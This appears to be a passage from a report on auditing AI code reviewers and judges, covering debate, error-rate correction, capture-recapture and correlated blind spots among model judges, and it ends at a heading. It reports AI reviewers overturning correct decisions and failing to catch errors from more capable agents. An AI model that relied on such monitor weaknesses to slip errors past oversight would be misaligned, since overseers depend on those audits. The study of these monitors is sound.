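*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports error rates for six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, that reviewed short Python and Java programs. When the models had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct programs and accepted 0.8% of the buggy ones. In 1,000 randomly chosen approvals from the running example, a critic with these rates would object to about six bad outputs and 59 sound ones.

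### One critic or two sides

One way to deal with the 59 false objections is to let someone defend the first decision. In a debate, two advocates argue opposite sides before a judge. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only slightly better than guessing. With a lone adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The experimenters had selected participants so that about half began with a mistaken view of the subject.

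AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. In one version, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. An operator who uses a model as the judge should therefore test the debate format on cases with known answers.

Part of debate's advantage in such experiments comes from how they set up consultancy, where the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes earlier experiments in which human judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that the comparison is fairer if the adviser may choose which answer to defend, because it then never has to argue for one it would not endorse.

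A critic who must object to every approval is like the adviser with an assigned side. In the running example, the critic would have to object to 158 sound approvals for every bad one. So critics should be allowed to report that they found nothing, and their reward should depend on the objections that survive, not the number they raise.

Presenting both sides can still reduce deference. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, some participants read arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. They moved less toward its answer and did better on the questions it got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A sensible compromise is to have one critic examine every sampled decision and bring in a defender only when the critic objects. At Farrag's rates, this would take about 65 debates per 1,000 approvals.

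### Settling the dispute

A critic should not decide whether its own objection is valid. The easiest independent check is a test that either passes or fails. In Farrag's experiment, an automatic filter tested the critics' proposed fixes to decide whether their objections were valid, and it cleared 62 of 195 programs that the critics had wrongly rejected. The other 133 stayed rejected, so tests alone would have left most of the false alarms uncorrected.

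Tests and answer keys can also be wrong. Farrag repeated an experiment by Jin and Chen and found that their code for one benchmark defined its tests but never ran them. After Farrag repaired the labels, further checks on programs the critics had rejected found real defects in 79 more programs labeled correct. Asking for an explanation and a fix had appeared to raise false rejections by 5.4 percentage points, but the increase was 2.2 points with the corrected labels. Many of the apparent false alarms were errors in the answer key. An operator should therefore have someone investigate at least a sample of the cases where a critic and a test disagree.

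Where no test exists, several human judges may do better than one. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while none of the panels of AI judges improved significantly. Discussion among similar AI judges could make results worse. Correct minorities gave up their answer more often than incorrect minorities adopted the correct one, though this pattern reversed on more diverse panels. Judges should vote before they talk, so that the operator has a record of what each thought independently.

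### How wrong the first decision must look

The judge also needs to know how serious a flaw must be, and how well the critic must prove it, to overturn the first decision. A strict standard leaves some errors uncorrected, but a lenient one lets critics replace sound decisions with their own preferences. Appeal courts often defer to trial judges for this reason, so a low reversal rate on appeal doesn't imply a low error rate at trial.

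*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) measured this trade-off with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. One copy of a model proposed one of seven policies, or received a proposal that Ali had chosen, and another copy reviewed it. The task was to find the policy with the best overall result among those that kept one party's outcome close enough to what that party wanted. Ali then applied two rules to the same set of reviews. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under an evidence gate, it took effect only if the reviewer's written record correctly showed that the proposal failed to protect that party and that the replacement did protect it. A program checked the record against the data.

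Under broad authority, each model made 85 of the 96 already correct proposals worse. The gate preserved all 96 by design, but it also blocked improvements to proposals that obeyed the rule without being the best available. The policy task had few such proposals (two for Qwen and six for Mistral). In a second task, choosing public projects, the reviewers with broad authority found the best option in 49 and 84 of 96 such cases, and the gate blocked all of these improvements.

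Ali also tried giving the reviewers an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate. Qwen then kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the protective rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither ever escalated. These are small models working on artificial tasks, so the numbers may not apply to stronger reviewers. Still, giving a reviewer the option to retain a decision does not ensure that it will use that option well.

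An audit can avoid some of this trade-off by separating measurement from action. The second reviewer records a fresh verdict without deferring to the first. The operator then applies a stricter standard to decide whether to change the original decision. A fresh verdict that disagrees with the first but doesn't meet the stricter standard may still be evidence of an error, and the estimate would leave it out if the operator recorded only the decisions that changed.

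### Naming the flaw

A second reviewer can reject a bad output for the wrong reason. Suppose a program deletes the wrong files, and the reviewer rejects it for a crash that doesn't happen. The verdict and the error count are both correct, but a programmer who acted on the review would look for the crash and ship the program with the deletion bug still in it. A reviewer who imagines faults will probably also reject correct programs.

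How often this happens depends on the material. In Farrag's short programs, AI judges found that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted bug. The restaurant overseers named the violated criterion in 98% of their correct rejections. Both tasks had a single planted error that the reviewer could see.

Results differ on harder reasoning. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban (a constructed language), with expert notes on the errors for most of them. They scored models separately on whether they recognized a flawed solution and whether they named the flaw the experts had found. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at recognizing flawed solutions, but worse at naming the flaw.

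One programming subset consists of arguments that correctly judge a program right or wrong but misidentify what is wrong with it. The best model identified the problem with the argument 40% of the time, compared with 26% for human experts. The task may be hard partly because the experts often disagreed about what the problem was. Another language model decided whether each answer matched the expert's, which adds some uncertainty to all the scores.

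Disputes are also easier to settle when the reviewer names a specific flaw. Contractors in the CriticGPT project agreed more about whether a critique had caught a particular known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. For each reversal, the reviewer should therefore state where the flaw is, which requirement it breaks and, if possible, how to reproduce the failure.

### A coding scheme for reversals

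Reversals can mean different things even when the adversarial reviewer names a flaw. The scheme below sorts them by whether the output was bad and whether the first reviewer could have known.

| Code | When it applies | Wrong in fact? | Wrong on the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive error | The output breaks a requirement, and the first reviewer had the evidence to see it | Yes | Yes |
| New evidence | The output breaks a requirement, but only material the first reviewer lacked reveals it | Yes | No |
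| Inadequate explanation | Nobody has shown a flaw in the output, but the stated reasons do not justify the approval | Not shown | Not shown |
| Reasonable disagreement | Competent reviewers differ, and no requirement settles the question | No | No |

An objection that fails altogether is not a reversal, but the reason it failed is worth recording. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists common reasons models reject correct code, including requirements nobody stated, imagined runtime errors, and complaints about speed when speed was not a requirement.

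Consider an invented case. An AI agent writes code to retry failed card payments. The instructions allow at most three attempts and forbid charging a customer twice. The first reviewer, a small model, sees the instructions and the changed file, and approves the change with the comment "Retry logic looks correct." A critic with access to the whole repository raises five objections:

1. The code creates a new transaction number for each attempt. A note in the changed file explains that the payment company recognizes repeats only by that number. If the first payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, the customer will pay twice. This is a substantive error.
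2. A settings file that the first reviewer could not see already makes the system try each payment three times. Together with the new code, that allows nine attempts. This is new evidence.
3. The approval comment does not mention double charging, the most serious risk in the instructions. This is an inadequate explanation.
4. The code waits one second between attempts, and the critic would double the wait each time. The instructions don't cover this, and two experienced engineers disagree about it. This is a reasonable disagreement.
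5. The code would crash on a payment with no card number. But another part of the program blocks such payments, so this objection fails.

The decision takes the code of its most serious surviving objection, which here is a substantive error. If the agent had reused the transaction number, the code would be new evidence. If the settings file had been harmless too, the review would not have shown that the approval was wrong. The operator might still ask for a better explanation or a longer wait, but neither request would add to the count of false approvals.

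The second reviewer should record one verdict after seeing only the first reviewer's material and another after seeing the rest, so that the first two codes can be told apart. Two people should then code each reversal independently. Chen and colleagues tested a similar procedure when they sorted the reasons for false alarms into four categories. Two human coders reached a kappa of 0.87 on a sample (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Their agreement with two AI coders was lower, at 0.71 to 0.76, so an operator who automates the coding should still have people check some of it.

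How reversals are coded can change the reported rate considerably. Suppose a random audit of 1,000 approvals produces 20 reversals: four substantive errors, two cases of new evidence, five inadequate explanations and nine reasonable disagreements. The reversal rate is 2%. The estimated false-approval rate is 0.6% if it counts all outputs that were actually bad, and 0.4% if it counts only those the first reviewer had enough evidence to reject.

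## Calculating the error rate when the second reviewer also errs

The 0.6% in that last audit is right only if the second review found every bad approval in the sample and nobody mistook a sound one for a bad one. To allow for both kinds of mistake, an operator also needs the second review's recall and false-reversal rate. Recall, s, is the share of the first reviewer's errors that the second review finds. The false-reversal rate, f, is the share of correct first decisions that it overturns.

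### The correction formula

Let e be the true error rate among approvals. The second reviewer rightly overturns a share s·e of all approvals and wrongly overturns a share f·(1 − e). The observed reversal rate q is the sum of the two:

q = s·e + f·(1 − e).

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = e·(s − f), so

e = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the running example, 60 of the 9,566 approvals are bad, so e is 0.63%. The second reviewer in this example has s = 80% and f = 2%. A random sample of 1,000 approvals contains about six bad ones, and the reviewer overturns about five of them. The reviewer also overturns about 20 of the 994 sound ones. The 25 reversals are 2.5% of the sample, about four times the true error rate. The formula gives the true rate: (0.0249 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.0063.

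Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers and work out when the uncorrected rate is too high or too low. In the notation used here, the reversal rate overstates the error rate when e is below f / (f + 1 − s), which is 9.1% for the second reviewer, and understates it when e is above that. The second reviewer could therefore make the first reviewer's approvals look worse than they are and its rejections look better. In the example, 68% of rejections are wrong, but with the same s and f only 55% would be reversed.

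An operator who sampled risky approvals more heavily should put the weighted reversal rate into the formula.

### Why the false-reversal rate matters so much

Nobody knows s and f exactly, so the table shows the error rate the operator would infer from the same 2.49% reversal rate under slightly different assumptions about the second reviewer.

| Assumed recall (s) | Assumed false-reversal rate (f) | Estimated error rate |
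|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0% | 0.63% |
| 70% | 2.0% | 0.72% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 0.56% |
| 80% | 1.5% | 1.26% |
| 80% | 2.5% | −0.01% |

An error of ten percentage points in the assumed recall, s, changes the estimate little, but an error of half a point in the assumed false-reversal rate, f, doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. This is because more than 99% of the approvals are sound, so f applies to nearly all of them and s to very few.

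Lee and colleagues build this uncertainty into the confidence interval. If the operator audits n approvals, measures f on n₀ approvals known to be sound and measures s on n₁ known to be bad, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − e)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ + e²·s(1 − s)/n₁ ] / (s − f)².

With n = 1,000, n₀ = 500 and n₁ = 100, the standard error is 1.02 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.63% the operator wants to measure. Uncertainty about f contributes 61% of the variance, and uncertainty about s contributes about 0.1%. More than a quarter of such audits would produce an estimate below zero. Even with unlimited audits and a perfectly known s, the operator would need about 12,400 known-sound approvals to estimate e to within half its value, and the whole example contains only 9,506.

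Choi and colleagues point out that running an automated judge on more outputs shrinks only the first of the three terms. They compared how many human verdicts it takes to calibrate a judge with how many it takes to audit the outputs directly, assuming the judge's verdicts cost nothing. On a set of multiple-choice questions, calibration needed fewer human verdicts than a direct audit for only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and judged model. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human verdicts as a direct audit. By the same calculation, calibrating the second reviewer in the running example would take about five times as many as a direct audit.

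### Confirming each reversal

Trusted verdicts do far more good when the operator spends them on the reversals. In the sample of 1,000, a trusted reviewer would have 25 reversals to examine and would uphold about five. With the false reversals gone, f is effectively zero and the formula becomes

e = (confirmed reversal rate) / s = 0.5% / 0.8 = 0.63%.

The 25 extra reviews reduce the standard error from 1.02 to 0.28 percentage points. The confirmation need not be perfect. If the trusted reviewer wrongly upholds one in ten false reversals, f drops from 2% to 0.2%, and the operator can use that value in the full formula.

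Confirming the second reviewer's findings doesn't reveal the bad approvals that the reviewer never questioned, so recall now matters more. Five confirmed errors in 1,000 imply an error rate of 0.63% if the second reviewer finds 80% of errors, but 1.25% if the reviewer finds only 40%.

### Planted errors and expert-settled cases

Planted errors can measure the second reviewer's recall as well as the first reviewer's miss rate. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Emad Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and checked that each could be detected, for example because a results table still contradicted an altered number in the abstract. Two open-weight models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify what they read. An operator who measured recall with one prompt and ran the audit with the other would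 get the error rate wrong by a factor of almost two.

Recall also varied widely by type of error. Working from text alone, one of the models found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, but neither found any of the statements that reversed the direction of a trend. Overall recall therefore depends on the mix of planted errors. If half are crashes, of which the reviewer finds 90%, and half are unauthorized deletions, of which the reviewer finds 30%, overall recall is 60%. If the real errors consist of 10 crashes and 90 deletions, the reviewer finds 9 crashes and 27 deletions. Dividing the total of 36 by 0.6 gives an estimate of 60 errors, but dividing each type by its own recall gives the correct 100. This correction is impossible for a type of error the reviewer never finds.

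The reviewer should not know which errors are planted, or how many. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that when the prompt disclosed the number of errors in a passage, GPT-5.4's score for counting them rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying them stayed at 0.20. Known incidents, which Anthropic has used to test its reviews, are a more realistic but incomplete alternative to planted errors.

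Measuring f requires approvals known to be sound, so planted errors don't help. Unchecked approvals won't work either, even though over 99% of them are sound. They include some bad ones, so the measured f would equal q and the formula would always give an error rate of zero. Experts therefore have to determine first which approvals are sound. If they check a random sample, it also serves as a direct audit, which estimates e without any correction.

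Experts disagree too. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), two experts who labeled the same 84 recordings of web agents agreed on 89.3% of them. Disagreement over one case in ten could easily hide an error rate of 0.63%. Li also had GPT-5.5 re-examine coding patches without seeing the automated test results or the verdicts of three language-model judges. Where most of the judges had rejected a patch that passed its tests, GPT-5.5 disputed the test result 49% of the time. Where all the judges agreed with the tests, it disputed the result about 3% of the time. GPT-5.5 may share the judges' mistakes, but the test results are probably wrong in some of these cases, as the answer key was in Farrag's experiment.

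### Capture and recapture

Operators can also estimate recall from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. They mark the animals they catch, then see how many of the animals in a second catch are marked.

Reviewers A and B work separately through all 9,566 approvals, and a trusted person confirms each objection. A finds 40 bad approvals, B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B found 20 of A's 40, so B's recall appears to be 50%. B's 30 would then be half the total, which makes 60. Together they found 50, so about ten remain undiscovered. In general,

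estimated total = (A's count × B's count) / overlap = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Chapman's version, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, gives 59.5 here and works better when counts are small. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the operator has to record how many errors only A found, only B found and both found, not just each reviewer's total.

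Software engineers have estimated the number of undiscovered defects this way since 1992, according to Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. The first study covered 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. In a later study, researchers put real defects back into four documents to check the estimates.

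The method fails when objections are not confirmed. If A and B each also raised false objections to 2% of the sound approvals, their lists would grow to about 230 and 220 entries with only 24 in common, and the estimate would be about 2,100 bad approvals instead of 60. Takamatsu and colleagues demonstrate a simpler case by counting how often one file uses a result from another in the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One of their two lists was the complete compiled record, and the other came from a text search. When one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the truth divided by the precision of the other list (the share of its entries that are real). One search had a precision of 81.8% and gave an estimate 1.22 times too high. It also missed 84% of the uses, but this did not affect the estimate.

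The method also requires A and B to find errors independently. If A specializes in security and B in arithmetic, they will seldom find the same errors, and the estimate will be too high. With an overlap of 10 errors instead of 20, the estimate would be 120. If the two reviewers are similar, the estimate will probably be too low.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose that 20 of the 60 bad approvals have a flaw that neither A nor B can recognize. Of the other 40, A finds 30, B finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40, which omits the 20 that neither can recognize. A's recall therefore appears to be 75% (30/40) when it is 50% (30/60).

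Language models often share blind spots of this kind. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

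If two reviewers each have recall s and their misses have correlation ρ, both will find a share s² + ρ·s(1 − s) of the errors. The table applies the correlation of 0.56 from Hossain and colleagues to the 60 bad approvals. They measured it on choices between responses, so the correlation for missed flaws could be quite different.

| Recall of each reviewer | Errors each finds | Errors both find | Estimated total (truth: 60) |
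|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 43.8 | 53 |
| 50% | 30 | 23.4 | 38 |
| 20% | 12 | 7.8 | 19 |

Capture and recapture thus performs worst with weak reviewers, for whom an operator would most want an estimate of what they missed.

Adding more judges helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Using the same correction as for approvals from one session, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Under this formula, any number of judges with that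 correlation would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent ones. People often disagree on these questions, and some of the models are old, but Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlation among newer and more accurate models.

It is less clear whether using a second reviewer from another company helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference for frontier models, with correlations of 0.40 among Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between providers. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time, and many of their errors may have been close to random.

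Blind spots shared with the first reviewer matter even when there is only one second reviewer. The only bad outputs in an audit of approvals are those the first reviewer missed, and a similar second reviewer will find them unusually hard to catch. In the running example, the first reviewer misses 30% of bad outputs. Suppose the second reviewer misses 20% of all bad outputs, and the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5. The second reviewer then catches 80% of all bad outputs but only 49% of those the first reviewer approved. An operator who divided the observed error rate by 0.8 would report 0.39% instead of 0.63%. The operator can avoid this by sending planted errors through the first reviewer and measuring the second reviewer's recall only on those the first reviewer approves.

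### Latent-class models

Some methods are meant to work without trusted verdicts. A latent-class model treats every output as either good or bad, although nobody observes which. Fitting the model gives the error rate, and each reviewer's s and f, that best explain how often the reviewers agree. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known version in 1979.

Two reviewers' verdicts supply three numbers: how often A objects, how often B objects and how often both do. That is too few to calculate the five unknowns, which are e and two error rates for each reviewer. Three reviewers supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove that three are enough if each does better than chance and their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that among outputs that are equally good or bad and otherwise similar, one reviewer's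 verdict doesn't help predict another's.

Shared blind spots violate that condition and can't be detected from the verdicts alone. If three models flag the same 2.5% of approvals, those approvals may be bad, or they may contain a harmless coding habit that all three models wrongly flag as a bug. The verdicts would be identical in both cases. A statistical model that assumes independence will classify the approvals as bad, because three independent reviewers would almost never flag the same good approvals.

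In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent. The estimate from a random audit, with human verdicts on 10% of the cases, stayed within about one point on average. With Kohli's nine judges, neither the Dawid–Skene method nor weighting the votes by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters.

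One response is to model the dependence between judges' errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds terms for how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree, and attributes this agreement to shared training data, architectures and prompts. This replaces the assumption that judges err independently with an assumption about the form of the dependence. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), if the judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, their judgments can support only a range of possible values, and narrowing that range requires information from outside the panel.

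### Calibration does not carry over to a new version

Since trusted verdicts are expensive, an operator who has measured s and f once will want to keep using those values after the AI system is updated. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the reviewer's verdict depends only on whether the output is good or bad.

Li tested that condition on 35 publicly released coding agents and 250 software problems. Three fixed judges (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) decided whether each patch solved its problem, and automated tests supplied the reference answer. Li then compared 20 pairs of older and newer agents under each judge, for 60 comparisons in total. Correcting the newer agent's score with error rates measured on the older one made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

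The correction formula shows why. For example, a judge might accept 85% of good patches from both versions, but 55% of the old version's bad patches and 65% of the new version's, because the new version's bad patches look more convincing. If 55% of the old version's patches and 60% of the new version's are actually good, the true improvement is five points.

The judge accepts 71.5% of the old patches and 77% of the new ones. Both rates are far too high, but subtracting one from the other cancels much of the excess, so the difference of 5.5 points is nearly right. Correcting the new rate with the old error rates gives (0.77 − 0.55) / (0.85 − 0.55) = 73.3%, an apparent improvement of 18.3 points. The judge's change in behavior added four points to the acceptance rate, and dividing by 0.30 increased that to 13. For Li's three judges, the median divisor was between 0.19 and 0.38.

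However, an operator who wants an error rate rather than a comparison still needs the correction. In this example, the uncorrected 77% is 17 points above the true rate, further off than even the badly corrected 73.3%.

Some of the increase in error in Li's experiment came from sampling noise, which the division also magnifies. In simulations where the judges treated all agents alike, the old calibration still made the average error 1.7 times as large, compared with 5.2 times in the real data. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through. On the cases it completed, its average error rose much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

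On the same problems, the judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of a different coding agent, though on the same 250 problems. If the pattern holds generally, a fixed reviewer will miss a growing share of errors as the AI system improves, and an operator who still uses the recall measured before the improvement will underestimate the error rate.

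Harmless habits can also shift the false-reversal rate f. In a test of customer-service agents, the written policy said not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The reference score did not account for the rule, but GPT-6 Sol often cited it when rejecting Claude's successful conversations. On retail tasks, GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude, although GPT-4o's reference score was nine points lower. In the running example, a new habit that raised f from 2% to 3% would make an unchanged error rate of 0.63% look like 1.9%.

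Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal on biology questions, where sharing a calibration between two models produced a confident but wrong ranking of them. One judge's s − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before sharing a calibration between them. Li points out that checking the judge on a fixed set of old outputs is not a substitute, because those outputs stay the same when the agent changes. After an update, the safest course is to audit a new random sample of current outputs.

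### Reporting a range

An operator who cannot justify single values for s and f may still be able to justify a range for each. The estimated error rate falls as either s or f rises, so the upper limits of both ranges give the lowest estimate and the lower limits give the highest. If s is between 70% and 90% and f is between 1.5% and 2.3%, a reversal rate of 2.49% is consistent with any error rate from 0.2% to 1.4%.

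Confirming reversals narrows this range, but it must also allow for sampling error. With five confirmed errors in 1,000 reviews, the 95% interval for the confirmed rate is 0.16% to 1.16%. Dividing the lower end by 0.9 and the upper end by 0.7, the limits on s, gives a range of 0.2% to 1.7%, provided those limits are right. Without evidence for a lower limit on s, the operator can report only that at least 0.16% of approvals are bad, with no upper limit.

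Some decisions may be of a kind on which nobody has measured the second reviewer's error rate. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, 20% of an agent's sessions were of this kind. The other 80% contributed 44.5 percentage points to the agent's success rate. The 20% could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the success rate could have been anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short sessions gave 43.1%, which was outside the range.

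Even a small group of this kind is a serious problem when errors are rare. If the second reviewer's error rates are unknown for 300 of the 9,566 approvals, the range widens by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of five times the true error rate. Trusted reviews of a few approvals drawn at random from those 300 would narrow the range more than any number of additional reviews of the other approvals.

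With a panel of models and no trusted verdicts, the width of the range depends on how strongly the models' errors might be related. In another example from Ameur and colleagues, assuming independence gave a success rate of 50.2%, while allowing for the dependence built into the simulation gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. The limit on dependence can't be estimated from the panel's own verdicts, so it must come from human verdicts or a range fixed in advance. Without such a limit, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting the independence estimate with a curve showing how the estimate changes as the assumed dependence grows, and they advise against ranking the agents.

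## Why challenged decisions are not a fair sample

Random audits cost money, and many institutions have never run one, but they do have records of contested decisions. The appraisal office of Dallas County, Texas, proposes a taxable value for every home each year, and owners who think the figure is too high can protest for free. *My Taxes are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) reports that 8.4% of households protested on their own in 2020, and that the office lowered the value in 69.7% of those cases.

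Owners who protested probably had better grounds than those who didn't, so we can't assume that 69.7% of all valuations were too high. But the valuations that nobody protested weren't necessarily right. To estimate the error rate from the reversal rate, we need to know how much more often people challenge wrong decisions than right ones.

### What makes people challenge a decision

People challenge only decisions that went against them. For example, an owner whose home the tax office has undervalued pays less tax and has no reason to protest, so protests provide almost no information about valuations that are too low.

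The loser must also have enough at stake to challenge a decision. In Dallas, 42% of owners protested their valuation when the home was worth over $500,000, compared with 8.9% when it was worth less than $100,000. Wealthier owners differ in other ways too, so Nathan and colleagues used Texas's cap on the taxable value of a main home. An owner above the cap saves nothing from a slightly lower valuation. They compared owners just below the cap with owners just above it and estimated that each extra $100 at stake raises the chance of a protest by about two percentage points.

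Paperwork and confusion can deter owners from protesting even when there is no fee. The researchers mailed instructions for protesting to 50,394 of 78,462 households, chosen at random. The most helpful version raised the protest rate by 3.5 percentage points, from 8.7%. They estimate that these obstacles deter owners as much as a fee of at least $232 would.

Challenging a decision is harder for some people than for others. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* bases a theory of lawsuits on the assumption that individuals vary more than corporations in how readily they sue. *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) reports that minority homeowners bear a disproportionate share of property tax but appeal less, partly because they lack information and expect discrimination. A group can therefore suffer more errors and still bring fewer challenges.

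People also consider how much they expect to gain when deciding whether to appeal. Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025), in *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?*, found that homeowners' decisions to appeal changed when they learned how much they could expect to gain, but not when they learned how many comparable households appeal.

Finally, the two sides may settle before a ruling. According to *Essays on the Economics of Patents* (Sorg, 2019), settlements hide many outcomes in patent lawsuits but very few in European patent oppositions. An AI system's operator in effect settles when a support worker lets an output through after a complaint, and the reversal rate leaves this out unless someone logs it as a reversal.

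### Silent errors

False approvals often go unnoticed, so nobody challenges them. Even when one causes visible harm, the people it harms may be unable to complain. The user got what they asked for, the AI system has no reason to challenge the approval, and a customer whose data a program leaks may never have heard of the reviewer that approved the program.

In the running example, the first reviewer made 294 false rejections and 60 false approvals. Suppose users contest 40% of the false rejections, or about 118, and someone traces two of the false approvals back to the reviewer. Then 98% of the errors the operator hears about are false rejections, compared with 83% of all the errors the reviewer made. If the operator adjusted the reviewer in response to complaints, the reviewer would become more lenient and approve more bad outputs.

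Blocking a command also hides whether it would have done harm, because the command never runs. Researchers who study bail call this the selective-labels problem, because courts can observe new crimes only by the defendants they release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks, which never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid a loan. Testing a credit score on past borrowers therefore measures its accuracy only among people the bank had already approved.

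### From reversal rate to error rate

A short equation shows how much the choice of challenges can distort a reversal rate. Consider one type of decision, such as rejections, and suppose that the second reviewer always rules correctly. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, c₁ the challenge rate among wrong decisions and c₀ the challenge rate among right ones. Out of N decisions, the second reviewer overturns N·e·c₁ and upholds N·(1 − e)·c₀. If r is the reversal rate, dividing the first number by the second gives

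r / (1 − r) = [e / (1 − e)] × (c₁ / c₀).

The left side is the odds of reversal among challenged decisions, meaning the chance of reversal divided by the chance of no reversal. It equals the true odds of error multiplied by the ratio of the two challenge rates.

Suppose a first reviewer makes 10,000 rejections, of which 500 are wrong. The error rate is 5%, and the odds of error are 1 to 19. If people challenge 40% of the wrong rejections and 1% of the right ones, a wrong rejection is 40 times as likely to be challenged as a right one. The odds of reversal among challenged rejections are then 40 to 19, so 68% of challenges succeed. The table shows what could happen if the operator then charged a fee for each challenge.

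| | Wrong rejections challenged | Right rejections challenged | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 200 (40%) | 95 (1%) | 68% |
| Fee deters only people with weak cases | 200 (40%) | 19 (0.2%) | 91% |
| Fee deters everyone in the same proportion | 40 (8%) | 19 (0.2%) | 68% |

The first reviewer's error rate is 5% in every row, but in the second row the second reviewer overturns nine in ten challenged rejections. In the third row, the reversal rate is the same as it was without the fee, but 460 wrong rejections stand instead of 300.

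A reversal rate of 68% implies an error rate of 5% only if people are 40 times as likely to challenge a wrong decision as a right one. If they are 10 times as likely, the error rate is 17%, and if they are 5 times as likely, it is 30%. If they are equally likely to challenge either, the error rate is 68%. A random audit is equally likely to select a given decision whether it is right or wrong, so its reversal rate needs no such correction.

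The equation also applies to changes over time. If the reversal rate rises from 68% to 81%, the odds of reversal have doubled. If the ratio stayed constant, the odds of error have also doubled, and the error rate has risen from 5% to 9.5%. But the reversal rate would also rise to 81% if the error rate stayed at 5% and the ratio doubled from 40 to 80, perhaps because users had learned which complaints succeed.

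If the second reviewer makes mistakes, the operator should first correct the reversal rate for the reviewer's recall and false reversals, both measured on challenged decisions. The corrected rate applies only to challenged decisions, so the operator still needs the ratio.

### The Priest–Klein model

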